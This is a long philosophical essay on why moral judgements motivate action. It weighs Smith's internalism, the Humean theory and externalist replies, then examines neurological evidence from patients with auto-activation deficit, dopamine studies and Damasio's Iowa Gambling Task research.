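The main problem with denying that moral judgements are beliefs is that moral sentences behave like statements of fact. Someone can accept "If giving is right, Nina's brother ought to give too" without approving of giving, so the words "giving is right" do not express approval in that sentence. Yet they must mean the same there as they do on their own, or we could not combine the sentence with "Giving is right" and conclude that the brother ought to give. Hare tried to account for such reasoning with a logic of imperatives. Blackburn, in his "quasi-realism",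 tries to show how judgements that begin as expressions of attitude can come to behave like beliefs.

Smith adds that we argue about morality as if there were something to get right. If one person says that an act is morally worthwhile and another denies it, we think that at least one of them is mistaken and ask for reasons. When people disagree about whether Turner or Pollock was the better painter, we are more willing to put it down to taste. A non-cognitivist can reply that we press moral disagreements only because we have to settle our conflicts. Smith answers that we also look for reasons that would convince an imagined rational creature with whom we have no conflict. This is some evidence for cognitivism, though a non-cognitivist could say that we want to have attitudes that anyone might share. Smith also notes that those who reject cognitivism seem to agree that it would be better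 to keep all three claims if possible.

### The amoralist

Externalists such as Philippa Foot, Peter Railton and Brink accept cognitivism and the Humean theory but reject internalism. For them, Nina's judgement is an ordinary belief, and it motivates her only if she has a suitable desire, such as concern for the hungry or a wish to do what is right. Brink thinks such desires may be widespread because they rest on deep features of human nature, perhaps including the sympathy Hume described.

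Philosophers who deny that moral judgements necessarily motivate appeal to the amoralist, who makes sincere moral judgements but doesn't care about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who has worked for twenty years to help the sick and poor because she judges that she ought to. She decides that she has done enough and loses all motivation to go on, but she still judges that she ought to help. She is neither depressed nor confused about what "ought" means. Some philosophers think that certain patients with brain damage are real amoralists.

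Internalists usually reply that an apparent amoralist does not really make the judgement. A criminal hoping for a shorter sentence may tell the court that what he did was "wrong", meaning only that other people call it wrong. This reply may be right about the criminal, but it is implausible for the aid worker, who has not changed her mind about anything. Some internalists therefore require only that a judgement be connected in the right way to *other* judgements that do motivate, such as the aid worker's own earlier ones or those of her community.

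Jon Tresan goes further and treats internalism as a point about which beliefs we call moral. On this proposal, a belief counts as moral only if motivation accompanies it, much as a man counts as a husband only if he has a spouse. The man could have existed without a spouse, and the belief without the motivation, so the separability claim still holds. This removes the contradiction, but internalism then no longer helps to explain why people want to do what they judge right.

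Smith defends internalism by considering why we deliberate. We judge that an option is desirable in order to decide what to do, and this would be pointless if we could always add, "Yes, but so what?" Foot's work on etiquette suggests a reply. Etiquette requires a third-person reply to a letter written in the third person, whatever our desires, yet we can recognise this rule and ignore it without being irrational. Smith concedes that we need a reason to think that moral judgements are different.

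Foot compares moral people to the citizens of Leningrad, who defended their besieged city out of love for it and were not troubled that reason did not require this love. Smith answers that a Leningrader could not sensibly disapprove of a Berliner for loving Berlin instead, because the Berliner is making no mistake. But we do disapprove of someone who cares only for himself, and we think there is something wrong with him. Smith concludes that we conceive of moral concern as something reason requires, though he recognises that we might be wrong about this. A Humean can also deny that disapproving of someone implies that he has made a mistake of reason, since for Hume disapproval is a feeling, and we can have it towards a cruel man who has made no such mistake.

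### A desire to do what is right

Smith's other objection is that externalists misdescribe good people. His example is a lifelong libertarian who becomes convinced that it is right to vote for the social democrats. If he is good and strong-willed, he will come to want to vote for them. The externalist has to explain this change by a desire separate from his new judgement, such as a standing desire to do whatever is right.

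Smith thinks this makes the voter's moral motivation objectionable. A man who desired only to do what is right would save his wife before a stranger because he believed it was right, not because he cared about her. Good people care directly about honesty, justice and the welfare of their children and friends. Strandberg (2007), in *Externalism and the Content of Moral Motivation*, quotes Smith's verdict that to care only about doing what one believes right is "a fetish or moral vice, not the one and only moral virtue".

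One reply is that a desire to do what is right is often admirable, and that someone with this desire can also love his wife. In *Smith on Moral Fetishism*, Lillehammer (1997) describes a woman who is temporarily tired of her husband and meets a charming stranger at a party. She judges that an affair would be wrong because of her husband's feelings. At that moment she doesn't care about his feelings, but she goes home because she wants to do what is right. Lillehammer also describes a father who learns that his son is a murderer and will face execution if he informs the police. If the father does inform them, we would hardly think better of him for wanting to do so for its own sake.

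In Pigden's more everyday case, a member of Amnesty International gladly writes a letter on behalf of a Peruvian philosopher whose opinions he shares. The next night he is asked to write for a prisoner whose beliefs he finds repellent. He would happily leave this man in jail, but he writes anyway because he thinks it is right. Such examples show that the desire to do what is right is not a vice in someone who has other concerns too.

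Externalists can also explain many changes of motive without this desire. Strandberg imagines a woman who refuses to give money to beggars because she thinks they will spend it on drugs. When she learns that they won't, she judges that she ought to give, and wants to. We can explain this by saying that she wanted to help people in need all along. Strandberg extends the explanation to people who change their basic moral views, if they already have desires that the new view appeals to. He accepts that the explanation does not cover every case.

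For the remaining cases, David Copp suggests that a good person may be disposed to want, for its own sake, whatever she judges to be right. Lillehammer likewise says that externalists can accept that moral beliefs cause desires directly, as long as they deny that failing to form the desire is always irrational. If they are right, the charge of fetishism no longer favours Smith's view over externalism, since the libertarian's new desire is just as direct on their view as on Smith's.

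Humeans who accept the generation claim, such as Sinhababu, may not be able to use this last reply. They would instead have to either deny that the step from the judgement to the new desire is reasoning, or appeal to the desire to do what is right. The examples of the party and the letter suggest that they can appeal to this desire without embarrassment.

### Beliefs that move us

The third option is to keep cognitivism and internalism and reject part of the Humean theory, as John McDowell and Mark Platts do. If Nina's belief that giving is right can motivate her by itself, or necessarily brings a desire with it, then that belief explains why she is motivated to give.

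Russ Shafer-Landau argues from experience that moral beliefs can motivate without a desire. He says that people who have resisted a strong temptation will explain that they believed they were doing the right thing, and will not report a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that such reports are unreliable. They also carry little weight against Smith, whose account allows for unfelt desires.

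People who keep their moral beliefs but lose their motivation are a problem for the view. McDowell and Margaret Little attribute the loss to a failure of understanding, in which someone in despair no longer sees her situation as a virtuous person would. Stocker's cases of despair count against this explanation. Shafer-Landau avoids the difficulty by holding that moral beliefs can motivate us by themselves but do not always do so, which means he gives up internalism as well.

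In *Intuition and Belief in Moral Motivation*, Kauppinen (2013) offers a compromise by separating moral beliefs from moral intuitions. He defines an intuition as how something strikes us when we think about it, which may conflict with what we believe, as in the Müller-Lyer illusion. He thinks moral intuitions consist of emotions such as anger and guilt, and so by their nature incline us to act. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to hand over Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but cannot bring himself to do it. According to Kauppinen, this is because handing Jim over does not *seem* right to Huck.

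Kauppinen holds that internalism is true of intuitions and externalism is true of beliefs, which would explain why both sides can find convincing examples. But this view solves the original problem by siding with externalists about moral belief. It also gives intuitions both directions of fit, towards different contents, and Humeans who object to combining belief and desire in one state may object to this too.

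### Smith's solution

In *The Moral Problem*, Smith keeps cognitivism, the weaker internalism and the Humean theory, and tries to explain why the weaker internalism is true by analysing what moral judgements are about. To judge that it is right to do something in certain circumstances is, roughly, to believe that one's fully rational self would want one to do it in those circumstances. This fully rational self is well informed, and its desires are as coherent and unified as possible. It advises the actual self rather than serving as a model to copy. A fully rational Nina would never forget a payment, but she would want the actual, forgetful Nina to set up a standing order.

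Nina might also believe that her fully rational self would want her to go to bed earlier, but that belief is not a moral judgement. Smith adds that a moral judgement must concern a certain kind of subject, which we identify by truisms about morality that anyone who understands the word "right" accepts. It must also concern what everyone would want if fully rational, not just what Nina would want.

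Smith's account of Nina's motivation runs as follows:

1. Nina judges that it is right to give. She therefore believes that she would want herself to give if she were fully rational.
2. If she does not want to give, she lacks a desire that, by her own lights, she would have for herself if she were fully rational. This is a form of practical irrationality.
3. So if she is rational, she wants to give.
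4. This desire, together with her belief that a standing order is a way of giving, leads her to set one up.

The argument depends mostly on the second step, which a comparison with belief makes plausible. Suppose a shopkeeper thinks that anyone who weighed the evidence properly would conclude that his shop is failing, but he does not believe that it is failing. These two attitudes do not contradict each other, yet he is clearly irrational. A rational person would change his mind about the shop. Smith thinks that our desires can fail to fit our beliefs in a similar way.

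The necessity and separability claims survive on this account, because Nina acts on a desire at step 4, and depression or weakness of will could leave her with the belief but not the desire. But Hume's limits on how reason can criticise desires do not survive, since Nina's indifference would be open to criticism even if she had made no mistake about famine or standing orders.

Hume had demanded something like this of his opponents. "'Tis one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it," he wrote in 3.1.1, and he asked them to prove a connection between the two that would hold in every well-disposed mind. He thought they could not, because we learn what causes what only from experience. Smith's connection, however, concerns what a person must want *if she is rational*. It is not a causal law, so someone whose moral belief has no effect on her desires is not a counterexample.

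Smith holds that it is irrational to be unmoved by one's moral judgement. Adina Roskies objects that this is trivial if being practically rational just means wanting to do what one judges best. Smith can answer that he explains rationality as coherence, which applies to beliefs as well as desires. Lillehammer objects that the principle applies however bad the judgement is. Huck Finn judges that he ought to hand over Jim, so if he has no inclination to do it, he is irrational on Smith's principle. Smith can accept this, because Huck's attitudes do not fit together, even though the fault lies in his judgement. Someone with a false belief may likewise be inconsistent if he rejects what follows from it.

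The aid worker is a harder case for Smith. He must say that she is irrational or that she no longer believes what she claims to believe. She might answer that she knows she ought to help the sick but has no opinion about what her fully rational self would want. Kauppinen allows for moral beliefs like hers, which are not tacitly about anything that would motivate a rational person. If such beliefs exist, Smith's analysis does not hold for all moral judgements, and externalism is right about the exceptions.

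### Would fully rational people agree?

Smith's theory makes moral truth depend on agreement. If Nina's fully rational self would want her to give, and another person's fully rational self would want people in Nina's position to keep their money, there is no single fact about what is right for her. In *The Moral Problem*, Smith held that our basic desires would converge if we were fully rational. According to Star, he first treated this as a conceptual truth that is fairly easy to recognise, and later as something closer to an open question.

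If rationality requires only that our desires be coherent, two rational people who know all the facts may still want different things. Pinkerton understood the film about the textile workers as well as Roberta did, but he despised the workers. If he and Roberta both learned all the facts and removed every conflict among their desires, their desires might still differ greatly, because they started from different ones.

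Smith later developed a richer account of rationality. In his essay "Internalism's Wheel", he argued that we should be ready to revise our idea of what is rational in the light of our judgements about reasons and morality. He admits that this is circular but thinks the circle is virtuous.

Smith's earlier symposium paper shows what a richer account might contain by comparing two principles. The first is that if it is desirable to do something, it is to that extent desirable to take the means to it. The second, the "principle of limited altruism", is that if you can relieve someone's pain by acting in some way, it is to that extent desirable to act in that way. Smith suggests that someone who accepts the conditions of either principle but rejects its conclusion may violate a norm of reason. If the second principle is valid, Pinkerton is irrational even if his contempt is coherent.

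Smith does not claim to have proved that the altruism principle is valid. A Humean will say that the means-end principle applies to anyone with an end, whereas the altruism principle appeals only to people who already care about others. Blackburn mocks the hope of proving unpleasant people unreasonable as "the holy grail of moral philosophy". Smith's circular method may persuade those who share his moral judgements, but it gives Pinkerton no independent reason to change.

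Smith still holds that if fully rational people would not converge, there are no moral facts. Every judgement that an act is right would then be false, a conclusion J. L. Mackie reached on other grounds. In the symposium paper, Smith mentioned the alternative of revising our idea of rightness so that what is right depends on whose rational desires are in question.

Neither result would bring back the original contradiction. Nina's judgement that giving is right would be false, but it would still be a belief about what she would want if she were fully rational, and it would still be irrational for her to hold it and not care. If she learned that fully rational people would disagree, she would have to give up the claim that giving is right for everyone in her position. She could still believe that her own fully rational self would want her to give, and on Smith's account a rational person with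 that belief would want to give.

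## Can people reason normally and yet have no drive to act?

Smith uses depression as an example of people keeping a moral judgement but losing the motivation to act on it, though it is hard to tell whether they still hold the judgement. Neurologists have described patients who seem to be a clearer case. After damage to a small area deep in the brain, these patients answer questions sensibly and do well on many intelligence tests, but do almost nothing if left alone.

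### Patients who wait for a prompt

The damage is usually in the basal ganglia, clusters of nerve cells beneath the cortex that form loops with the frontal lobes. They include the caudate nucleus, the putamen and the globus pallidus. The most severe loss of drive is akinetic mutism, in which patients are awake but hardly move or speak. People with abulia, a milder condition, do little without prompting and are slow to answer questions. Bhatia and Marsden (1994), in *The behavioural and motor consequences of focal lesions of the basal ganglia*, found abulia in 28 per cent of published cases of caudate damage, but in only 10 per cent of cases of damage to the putamen or globus pallidus.

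In 1981 Dominique Laplane, a neurologist at the Salpêtrière hospital in Paris, described a man who became inert after a wasp sting damaged his brain. Laplane, Baulac and colleagues (1984), in *Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia*, reported three similar patients who had normal intellectual capacities and little or no difficulty in moving. Their inertia lifted when someone stimulated them. Laplane later called the condition auto-activation deficit. Laplane and Dubois (2001), in *Auto-Activation Deficit*, say that it affects what patients do, think and feel of their own accord, and outside stimulation can completely reverse it. One of their patients stood at his lawn mower for 45 minutes until his son spoke to him.

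*Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* (Habib, 2004) describes several other cases. A retired police officer of 64 never asked for food, even after more than 24 hours without any, and ate dishes he used to dislike as readily as his favourites. A young woman whose parents left her under a beach umbrella lay there for hours as the sun moved round, and was badly burnt. *Drowning Mr. M* (Scientific American, 2005) reports that she felt the heat. It also describes a man who dived into his pool, stopped swimming and sank, though he knew that a few kicks would save him. He swam up when he saw his daughter coming to rescue him, and later told his family he just hadn't wanted to swim any more.

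Mr. M resembles Ben with his tablets, but Ben is indifferent only to his health, whereas patients like Mr. M have lost interest in nearly everything. Habib's paper describes a university professor who used to start work at three in the morning. After small strokes on both sides of his brain, he would sit silently in front of his neurologist until the first question came, then answer briefly and to the point. When the neurologist asked what he had been thinking about, he always said he had been thinking of nothing. He showed no sign of depression in seven years.

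The professor's memory was intact and his general intelligence high. But he did very badly on a card-sorting test in which people have to discover the sorting rule by trial and error, and had not found the first rule after 50 attempts. The police officer was moderately impaired on the same test. So the patients' reasoning is largely but not entirely spared.

Two patients who recovered unevenly give better evidence that drive and reasoning can be impaired separately. Habib describes a travelling salesman who had two small strokes in the thalamus, a relay in the same loops. His memory and abstract reasoning recovered within a year, but his inertia did not change. Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues (2019), in *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, followed a kitchen aide known as LD, whose heart had stopped after a heroin overdose. Between 15 and 36 months afterwards, his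 scores for emotional indifference and loss of drive improved by about 75 per cent, and he began to go shopping and choose films to watch. His planning, memory and mental flexibility remained poor. Both men had other damage that might have affected the results, but it is hard to see how a single fault could produce both patterns.

Even so, the patients are not clear examples of people who reason well and remain unmoved by their conclusions. Many of them say that their minds are empty unless someone speaks to them. If the young woman on the beach never thought "I ought to move into the shade", her inertia doesn't show that such a thought would have failed to move her. The patients may also have stopped reasoning unprompted, and a test in which an examiner asks all the questions won't reveal that.

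### Effort for reward

The neurologist Masud Husain and his colleagues measured how a patient known as KD responded to rewards. *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes him as a sociable man of 41 who became withdrawn after strokes damaged the globus pallidus on both sides of his brain. He lost his job and did not get round to claiming unemployment benefit. He had loved music, but after moving flat he "couldn't be bothered" to set up his stereo. His IQ was normal, he was not depressed, he did not report an empty mind, and he knew that he had changed.

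KD did two eye-movement tasks. In the first, a red light turned amber and then green. The sooner he looked at a target after the green light, the more money he won, up to £1.50, but he lost 10p if he looked before it. It takes about a fifth of a second to start an eye movement, so anyone who wants the larger sums has to begin before the light turns green and risk the fine. In the second task, the target appeared on the left or the right, and only one side paid, with no fine. Healthy people look slightly faster towards the side that pays.

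After the first tests, KD took levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in responses to reward. He later stopped for four weeks and then began ropinirole, which acts directly on dopamine receptors.

| | Early eye movements in the first task | Winnings per trial | Speed advantage for the paying side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy men | 42% | 18p | 13 ms |
| KD, untreated | 8% | 14p | 1 ms |
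| KD, after 12 to 24 weeks on levodopa | 33% | 23p | 36 ms |
| KD, four weeks off levodopa | close to untreated level | 14p | not significant |
| KD, on ropinirole | 45% | 27p | 25 ms |

On ropinirole he also talked more freely, took more interest in what was going on around him and found a job. His score on a questionnaire about initiative and interest fell from an abnormal 8 out of 12 to a normal 4.

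Practice cannot explain all of KD's improvement, because his sensitivity to reward disappeared when he stopped levodopa. A single dose of the drug did not make healthy volunteers more sensitive to reward. But KD is one man, and Adam and colleagues did not compare his drugs with a placebo. Dopamine drugs do not help everyone. LD took up to 750 milligrams of levodopa a day with no visible benefit.

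In a larger experiment, Schmidt and colleagues (2008), in *Disconnecting force from money*, compared 13 patients with auto-activation deficit with 13 unmedicated patients with Parkinson's disease, in which the brain loses dopamine. In one task, the patients squeezed a handgrip as hard as they were told to. In the other, they could win various sums of money depending on how hard they squeezed. The two groups followed the instructions equally well, and their skin reacted similarly to the sums on offer, a sign of emotional response. But only the Parkinson's patients squeezed harder for larger sums. The patients with auto-activation deficit seem to have registered the sums without adjusting their effort. This inference would be firmer with a healthy comparison group, since Parkinson's disease often causes apathy too.

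Other researchers study milder apathy by having people make choices about effort. In *Fronto-motor circuits linked to effort-based decision-making and apathy in healthy subjects* (2025), volunteers accepted or refused 16 offers, each pairing one of four rewards, from 1 to 20 euro cents, with one of four levels of biceps effort, from 20 to 80 per cent of their maximum. They accepted more offers when the reward was larger and fewer when the effort was greater, and their choices were related to their apathy scores. *Day-to-day fluctuations in motivation drive effort-based decision-making* (2025) used a smartphone game and found that more apathetic people chose less effortful options over the next two weeks. The estimated difference was about 4 percentage points, with a plausible range of 0.5 to 8.

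Depression has a similar effect. *A computational approach to understanding effort-based decision-making in depression* (2025) tested 41 people with depression and 46 who had recovered from it, all unmedicated, on a task in which they could squeeze a grip to gather apples. Both groups were less willing to make an effort than healthy volunteers. Low mood at the time cannot be the whole explanation, since the recovered group was also less willing.

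A person may refuse an offer because she cares little about the reward or because she strongly dislikes the effort. *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of motivation* treats this as a key distinction in the study of apathy. KD's problem seems to have been with reward. *Apathy in older adults is associated with selective overweighting of effort*, a recent study of choices between everyday activities, found that apathetic people gave extra weight to effort, even after allowing for depression or impulsiveness. On Sinhababu's account, a dislike of effort is an aversion and therefore a desire. So an apathetic pensioner who stays at home may not lack desires. She may want to see her friends but want even more to avoid the trouble of going out.

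### Wanting and liking

Kent Berridge, an American neuroscientist, has shown that enjoying something and pursuing it can occur separately in animals, although we usually expect people to pursue what they enjoy. He measures how much a rat likes a taste by its facial reactions. Rats lick their lips at sugar and gape at bitter tastes, much as human babies do. He measures "wanting" by what a rat does to get the food, and puts the word in quotation marks because he means a pull towards a reward, which need not involve a conscious plan.

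Berridge and his colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine in some rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved if no one had fed them. Yet when the experimenters put sugar solution in their mouths, they licked their lips like other rats. In other experiments, an electric current in the hypothalamus made rats eat much more, but their facial expressions did not suggest that they liked the food more. So dopamine seems to matter more for "wanting" than for liking.

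The human patients do not show such a clean separation. The police officer had stopped preferring some foods to others, and the professor said that he did things without liking them. The location of the damage may explain this. Habib cites Berridge's view that the lower part of the globus pallidus is essential for a normal pleasure response to sweet tastes, so damage to these circuits might reduce both drive and pleasure.

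Sinhababu thinks that desire is essentially linked with both motivation and pleasure. Berridge's results seem to count against this, but Sinhababu means pleasure at good news or at the thought of getting what one wants. A rat that licks its lips is reacting to sugar already in its mouth. To test Sinhababu's theory, one would have to find out whether a rat without dopamine is pleased when it learns that sugar is coming.

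The results bear more directly on Hume's account of how believing that something will be pleasant leads to a desire for it. Suppose Clara loses most of her dopamine. She might still believe that a mango would be delicious, and enjoy it if someone fed it to her, but have no desire to buy one. In that case, her belief would produce a desire only with a working dopamine system. That doesn't tell us whether the system supplies a standing desire for pleasure or only makes her prone to want what she expects to enjoy.

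### Is the reward system where desires are?

In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), Timothy Schroeder (not the Schroeder who wrote *The Humean Theory of Reasons*) identifies desire with the workings of the brain's reward system. On this theory, a mother wants her daughter to be happy if her brain treats the daughter's happiness as a reward. Finding out that her daughter is happy sets off a dopamine signal that shapes what the mother learns. Desires normally cause action and pleasure, but neither is what makes something a desire. This would answer the charge that the Humean theory is true by definition, since a scientist could in principle look for a desire without first seeing what the person does.

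Schroeder argues that the reward system is essential to normal action. It influences the parts of the brain that select movements, and in severe Parkinson's disease, when most of its dopamine is gone, people have great difficulty starting to move. He allows exceptions for habits and tics.

Joshua May replies, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a desire could precede every normal action and still come after the belief about what one ought to do. Suppose Ben decides that he ought to get treatment, and then takes his tablets. Sinhababu would say that Ben already had a relevant desire, while Darwall would allow that he acquired it by reaching this conclusion. In either case, damage to his reward system would stop him from acting.

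May's reply is right, and it applies to the effort experiments too. Those experiments offered people money, which most people already want. To decide between Darwall and Sinhababu, researchers would have to find someone whose reward system did not respond to a certain outcome, give her reasons to think that the outcome mattered, and see whether the response appeared once she was convinced. They would also have to rule out the possibility that the reasons had merely engaged a desire she already had.

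Showing that the reward system is necessary for action does not show that its activity is desire, since that activity might instead turn desire into action. *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* (2020), a review of research on such patients, reports that many of them know what they want to do and talk about their plans, but cannot get started. If these patients describe themselves accurately, they have kept the desire and lost something else. Schroeder can agree, because on his theory a desire may survive when its connection with movement is broken. KD's brain scan fits this, since it showed that the main dopamine supply to his basal ganglia was intact. But if desires often survive without leading to action, a failure to act is weaker evidence that the desire is missing.

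### Acting on request

The same patients raise a problem for the necessity claim, which implies that they should do nothing at all if auto-activation deficit removes desires. They dress when their families tell them to, and squeeze a handgrip exactly as hard as an experimenter asks. These actions are not tics or habits, since a patient who squeezes to a set level understands the instruction and adjusts his grip to meet it.

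Smith can say that the experimenter's request gives the patient a desire to comply, since someone who adjusts his grip until it reaches the right level has a goal. This reply relies on Smith's broad sense of "desire", and it does not explain why the request gave the patient a goal when the money did not.

The professor is a harder case, because he did some things without being asked. "I do things just because I ought to, without any liking or enthusiasm," he said, and he ate only "by principle". Taken literally, his words describe a man who had lost nearly all his desires in the ordinary sense but was still moved to act by his belief about what he ought to do, which is what anti-Humeans say can happen.

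But he did very little. He gave some of his classes, which he called a routine, and sat through board meetings where he never spoke first. Habit could account for much of this. If beliefs about duty could move people without desire, we would expect the professor to have done much more of what he thought he ought to do, unless the damage had also changed his beliefs. A fairer reading is that the belief moved him weakly, or that it needed some desire that the strokes had not entirely destroyed. We cannot rule out the second possibility, because the damage in these patients is partial. Even KD, whose strokes hit the globus pallidus on both sides, had some of it left.

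Researchers could make progress by looking for the other signs of desire that Sinhababu lists. If a patient squeezes the grip only because someone asked him to, they could check whether he is pleased when he reaches the right level and uneasy when he misses it. Schmidt and colleagues recorded skin responses to the money on offer. Taking the same measurement when a patient fails to do what the experimenter asked would show whether he minds.

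## Does damage to emotion leave judgement sound but choice poor?

Patients with auto-activation deficit do almost nothing unless someone prompts them. The neurologist Antonio Damasio and his colleagues at the University of Iowa have studied people who do plenty and who reason well in the laboratory, but who keep making choices that ruin them. These patients have damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, above the eyes.

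### A ruined accountant

The best-known of these patients is EVR, whom Damasio calls "Elliot" in *Descartes' Error* (1994). He was a successful accountant. According to *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, he was also happily married, with two well-adjusted children, and a leader in his community. When he was about 35, surgeons removed a large tumour, and he was left with damage to both frontal lobes.

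*Executive function in high-functioning autism* reports that EVR then drifted through several jobs, went through two divorces in two years, and went bankrupt after a risky venture with a business partner of doubtful reputation. Choosing a restaurant could take him two hours or more. According to the original case report, quoted in *Economic and social values in the brain*, he would discuss each restaurant's seating plan and the details of its menu.

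The patient's measured intelligence was so high that he seemed to be faking illness, and no laboratory test showed what was wrong with him. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues report in *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (1994) that he had perfect scores on the card-sorting test that the silent professor had failed. His memory was intact and he was not impulsive. When examiners described social problems and ethical dilemmas to him, his solutions were about as good as those of healthy people.

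### Four decks of cards

Antoine Bechara, working with Damasio, designed a game, now known as the Iowa Gambling Task, to expose the problem. A player gets $2,000 in play money and has to win as much as possible by turning over cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card wins money, and some also carry a penalty. The player doesn't know how the decks differ, or that the game ends after 100 cards.

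| Deck | Win on each card | Penalties in ten cards | Result of ten cards | Average per card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $1,250 in frequent, smaller losses | −$250 | −$25 |
| B | $100 | $1,250 in rare, larger losses | −$250 | −$25 |
| C | $50 | $250 in frequent, smaller losses | +$250 | +$25 |
| D | $50 | $250 in rare, larger losses | +$250 | +$25 |

Ten cards from deck A or B win $1,000 (10 × $100) but cost $1,250, so the decks that pay more on each card lose money in the long run. Players cannot work this out exactly as they go. Bechara and his colleagues asked healthy people with excellent memories to keep track aloud, and even they could not say how much each deck had gained or lost them.

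In 1994 the researchers compared 44 healthy people, nine patients with damage to other parts of the brain, and a group made up of EVR and six patients like him. The healthy players tried all the decks, favoured A and B at first, and then moved to C and D. So did the patients with other damage, although several had poor memories. EVR and the patients like him kept going back to A and B. EVR played the game three more times over the following months and did no better, whereas healthy players improved with practice.

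Bechara and colleagues considered whether the patients were unusually attracted by winning, were indifferent to losing, or ignored later consequences. To find out, they reversed the payoffs, so that the penalty came immediately and the reward later. The patients were now influenced more by the immediate penalty than by the delayed reward, which counts against the first two explanations. *Decision making in frontotemporal dementia* adds that healthy players learned to prefer the good decks in this version too, while the patients again favoured the bad ones. Bechara and colleagues concluded that the patients had a kind of "myopia" for the future.

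But this doesn't fully explain their choices. Any penalty comes as soon as the player turns the card, so someone who thought only about the next card would still have reason to avoid decks A and B.

### Knowing and choosing

The Iowa group also measured tiny changes in sweating, a sign of emotional arousal, by how well the skin conducted electricity. In *Failure to Respond Autonomically to Anticipated Future Outcomes* (1996), they compared these responses in seven patients and 12 healthy people. In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), they took the same measurements and paused the game from time to time to ask players what they knew about it.

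Before healthy players could say which decks were good and which were bad, they had begun to sweat slightly when about to choose from a bad deck and to prefer the good ones. On average, they had a hunch by about the 50th card and could explain the game by about the 80th, though three in ten never could explain it. The patients never sweated in this way before a risky choice, but they did after seeing what a card had won or lost them, so they could still react to outcomes.

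Some of the patients worked out that decks A and B would lose them money, and could say so, but kept choosing from them even though they were trying to win. They look like real cases of what Korsgaard calls "true irrationality", which she illustrates with an imaginary man who wants to recover but leaves his tablets in the drawer.

Damasio (1996), in *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*, offers an explanation. "Somatic" means bodily, and a somatic marker is a bodily state, or the brain's representation of one, that comes to stand for how things turned out before:

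1. Someone in a certain kind of situation feels an emotion, such as dismay at losing money, which involves changes in the body.
2. The ventromedial cortex stores a link between that kind of situation and the emotion.
3. When a similar choice comes up, the link brings back the bodily state, or only the brain's representation of it.
4. The state marks the option as good or bad. The person may notice it as a gut feeling, or it may bias the choice without her noticing.

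Damasio thinks markers make reasoning manageable by letting us drop some options quickly and think carefully about the rest. Without markers, he says, options and their outcomes become "virtually equalized", and the person has to compare them all by logic, which is slow and often goes wrong. This would explain why EVR spent two hours trying to choose a restaurant. It would also explain why some patients kept choosing from decks they knew were bad, since they had no alarm when they reached for deck B.

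### What do healthy players know?

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, doubted that healthy players chose well before they knew why. In the Iowa experiment, players answered very general questions, such as what they knew about the game and how they felt about it. People often leave things out when they answer such questions, especially things they are not yet sure of. Maia and McClelland therefore asked 20 students more precise questions, having them rate each deck, estimate its average result, and name the one they would choose if they had to stick with it for the rest of the game. Another 20 students answered the original questions.

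The second group gave much the same results as the original players. But most of the first group could identify a good deck when first asked, after 20 cards. From then on, the students' answers were better than their choices. Almost everyone who was choosing well could also give figures that justified the choice. One exception seemed to be choosing at random, and another had explained in words what was wrong with the bad decks.

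For this comparison, a good deck was one that had done best for that student so far, because the $100 decks are ahead early in the game. In a later reply, Maia and McClelland (2005) used the usual definition and found that at least 80 per cent of the students knew by the 50th card that the $50 decks were better.

So players may sweat before choosing a bad deck because they already know that it is bad. The sweating may not even be a response to badness. In another experiment that Maia and McClelland describe, researchers rearranged the payoffs so that the good decks were more variable than the bad ones. Players then sweated more before choosing from the good decks, although they clearly preferred them. The Iowa group answered that the body might be signalling something good in this version and something bad in the original. If so, a player can't tell from sweating alone which decks to avoid.

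Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that their hypothesis is about emotion and does not require that players be unaware of what they know. They asked why, if knowledge causes the sweating, patients who knew which decks were bad did not sweat before choosing them. Maia and McClelland answered that in healthy people conscious knowledge may guide both the choice and the sweating, and that brain damage could cut it off from both. The missing response would then be a second effect of the damage, not the cause of the bad choices.

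Maia and McClelland studied healthy students and did not measure sweating. Their results therefore weaken the case for unconscious markers in healthy people but do not affect the most striking result about the patients.

### Reordered decks

A simpler explanation of the patients' choices is that they find it hard to change a response that was previously rewarded. The original game encourages this mistake. According to Maia and McClelland, deck B wins $100 on each of the first nine cards and then costs $1,250, so players have good reason to like it until the loss.

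The neuroscientists Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested this explanation by changing only the order of the cards within each deck, so that the bad decks no longer looked better at the start. Patients with ventromedial damage then did as well as healthy players overall. In *Different Underlying Impairments in Decision-making Following Ventromedial and Dorsolateral Frontal Lobe Damage*, Fellows and Farah (2005) conclude that these patients do badly in the original game largely because they have difficulty reversing what they have learned. They also found that patients with damage higher up and further to the side in the frontal lobes do badly for some other reason. Bechara and his colleagues agree, and suggest that this second group has trouble with working memory.

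If the patients chose badly because they lacked somatic markers, they should have had difficulty with the reordered decks too. The Iowa group replied that the hypothesis can explain why patients fail to drop a response that used to pay, because doing so requires an emotional "stop" signal. They added that EVR and many similar patients do very well on the card-sorting test, which also requires people to change what they are doing. Maia and McClelland answered that changing the sorting rule depends on a different part of the frontal lobes. They also pointed to a direct route from the ventromedial cortex to the striatum, a deep brain structure that helps to select actions. Damage to the parts of the striatum on this route also makes it hard to reverse a learned response, so the signal may not need to involve the body.

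The reordered decks are strong evidence against the broad claim that these patients cannot take future losses into account. But the patients can still fail to act on what they know. In an earlier experiment by Edmund Rolls and his colleagues, patients with ventral frontal damage won points by touching one pattern on a screen and leaving another alone. When the rule was reversed, they could say that it had changed, but they kept responding as before.

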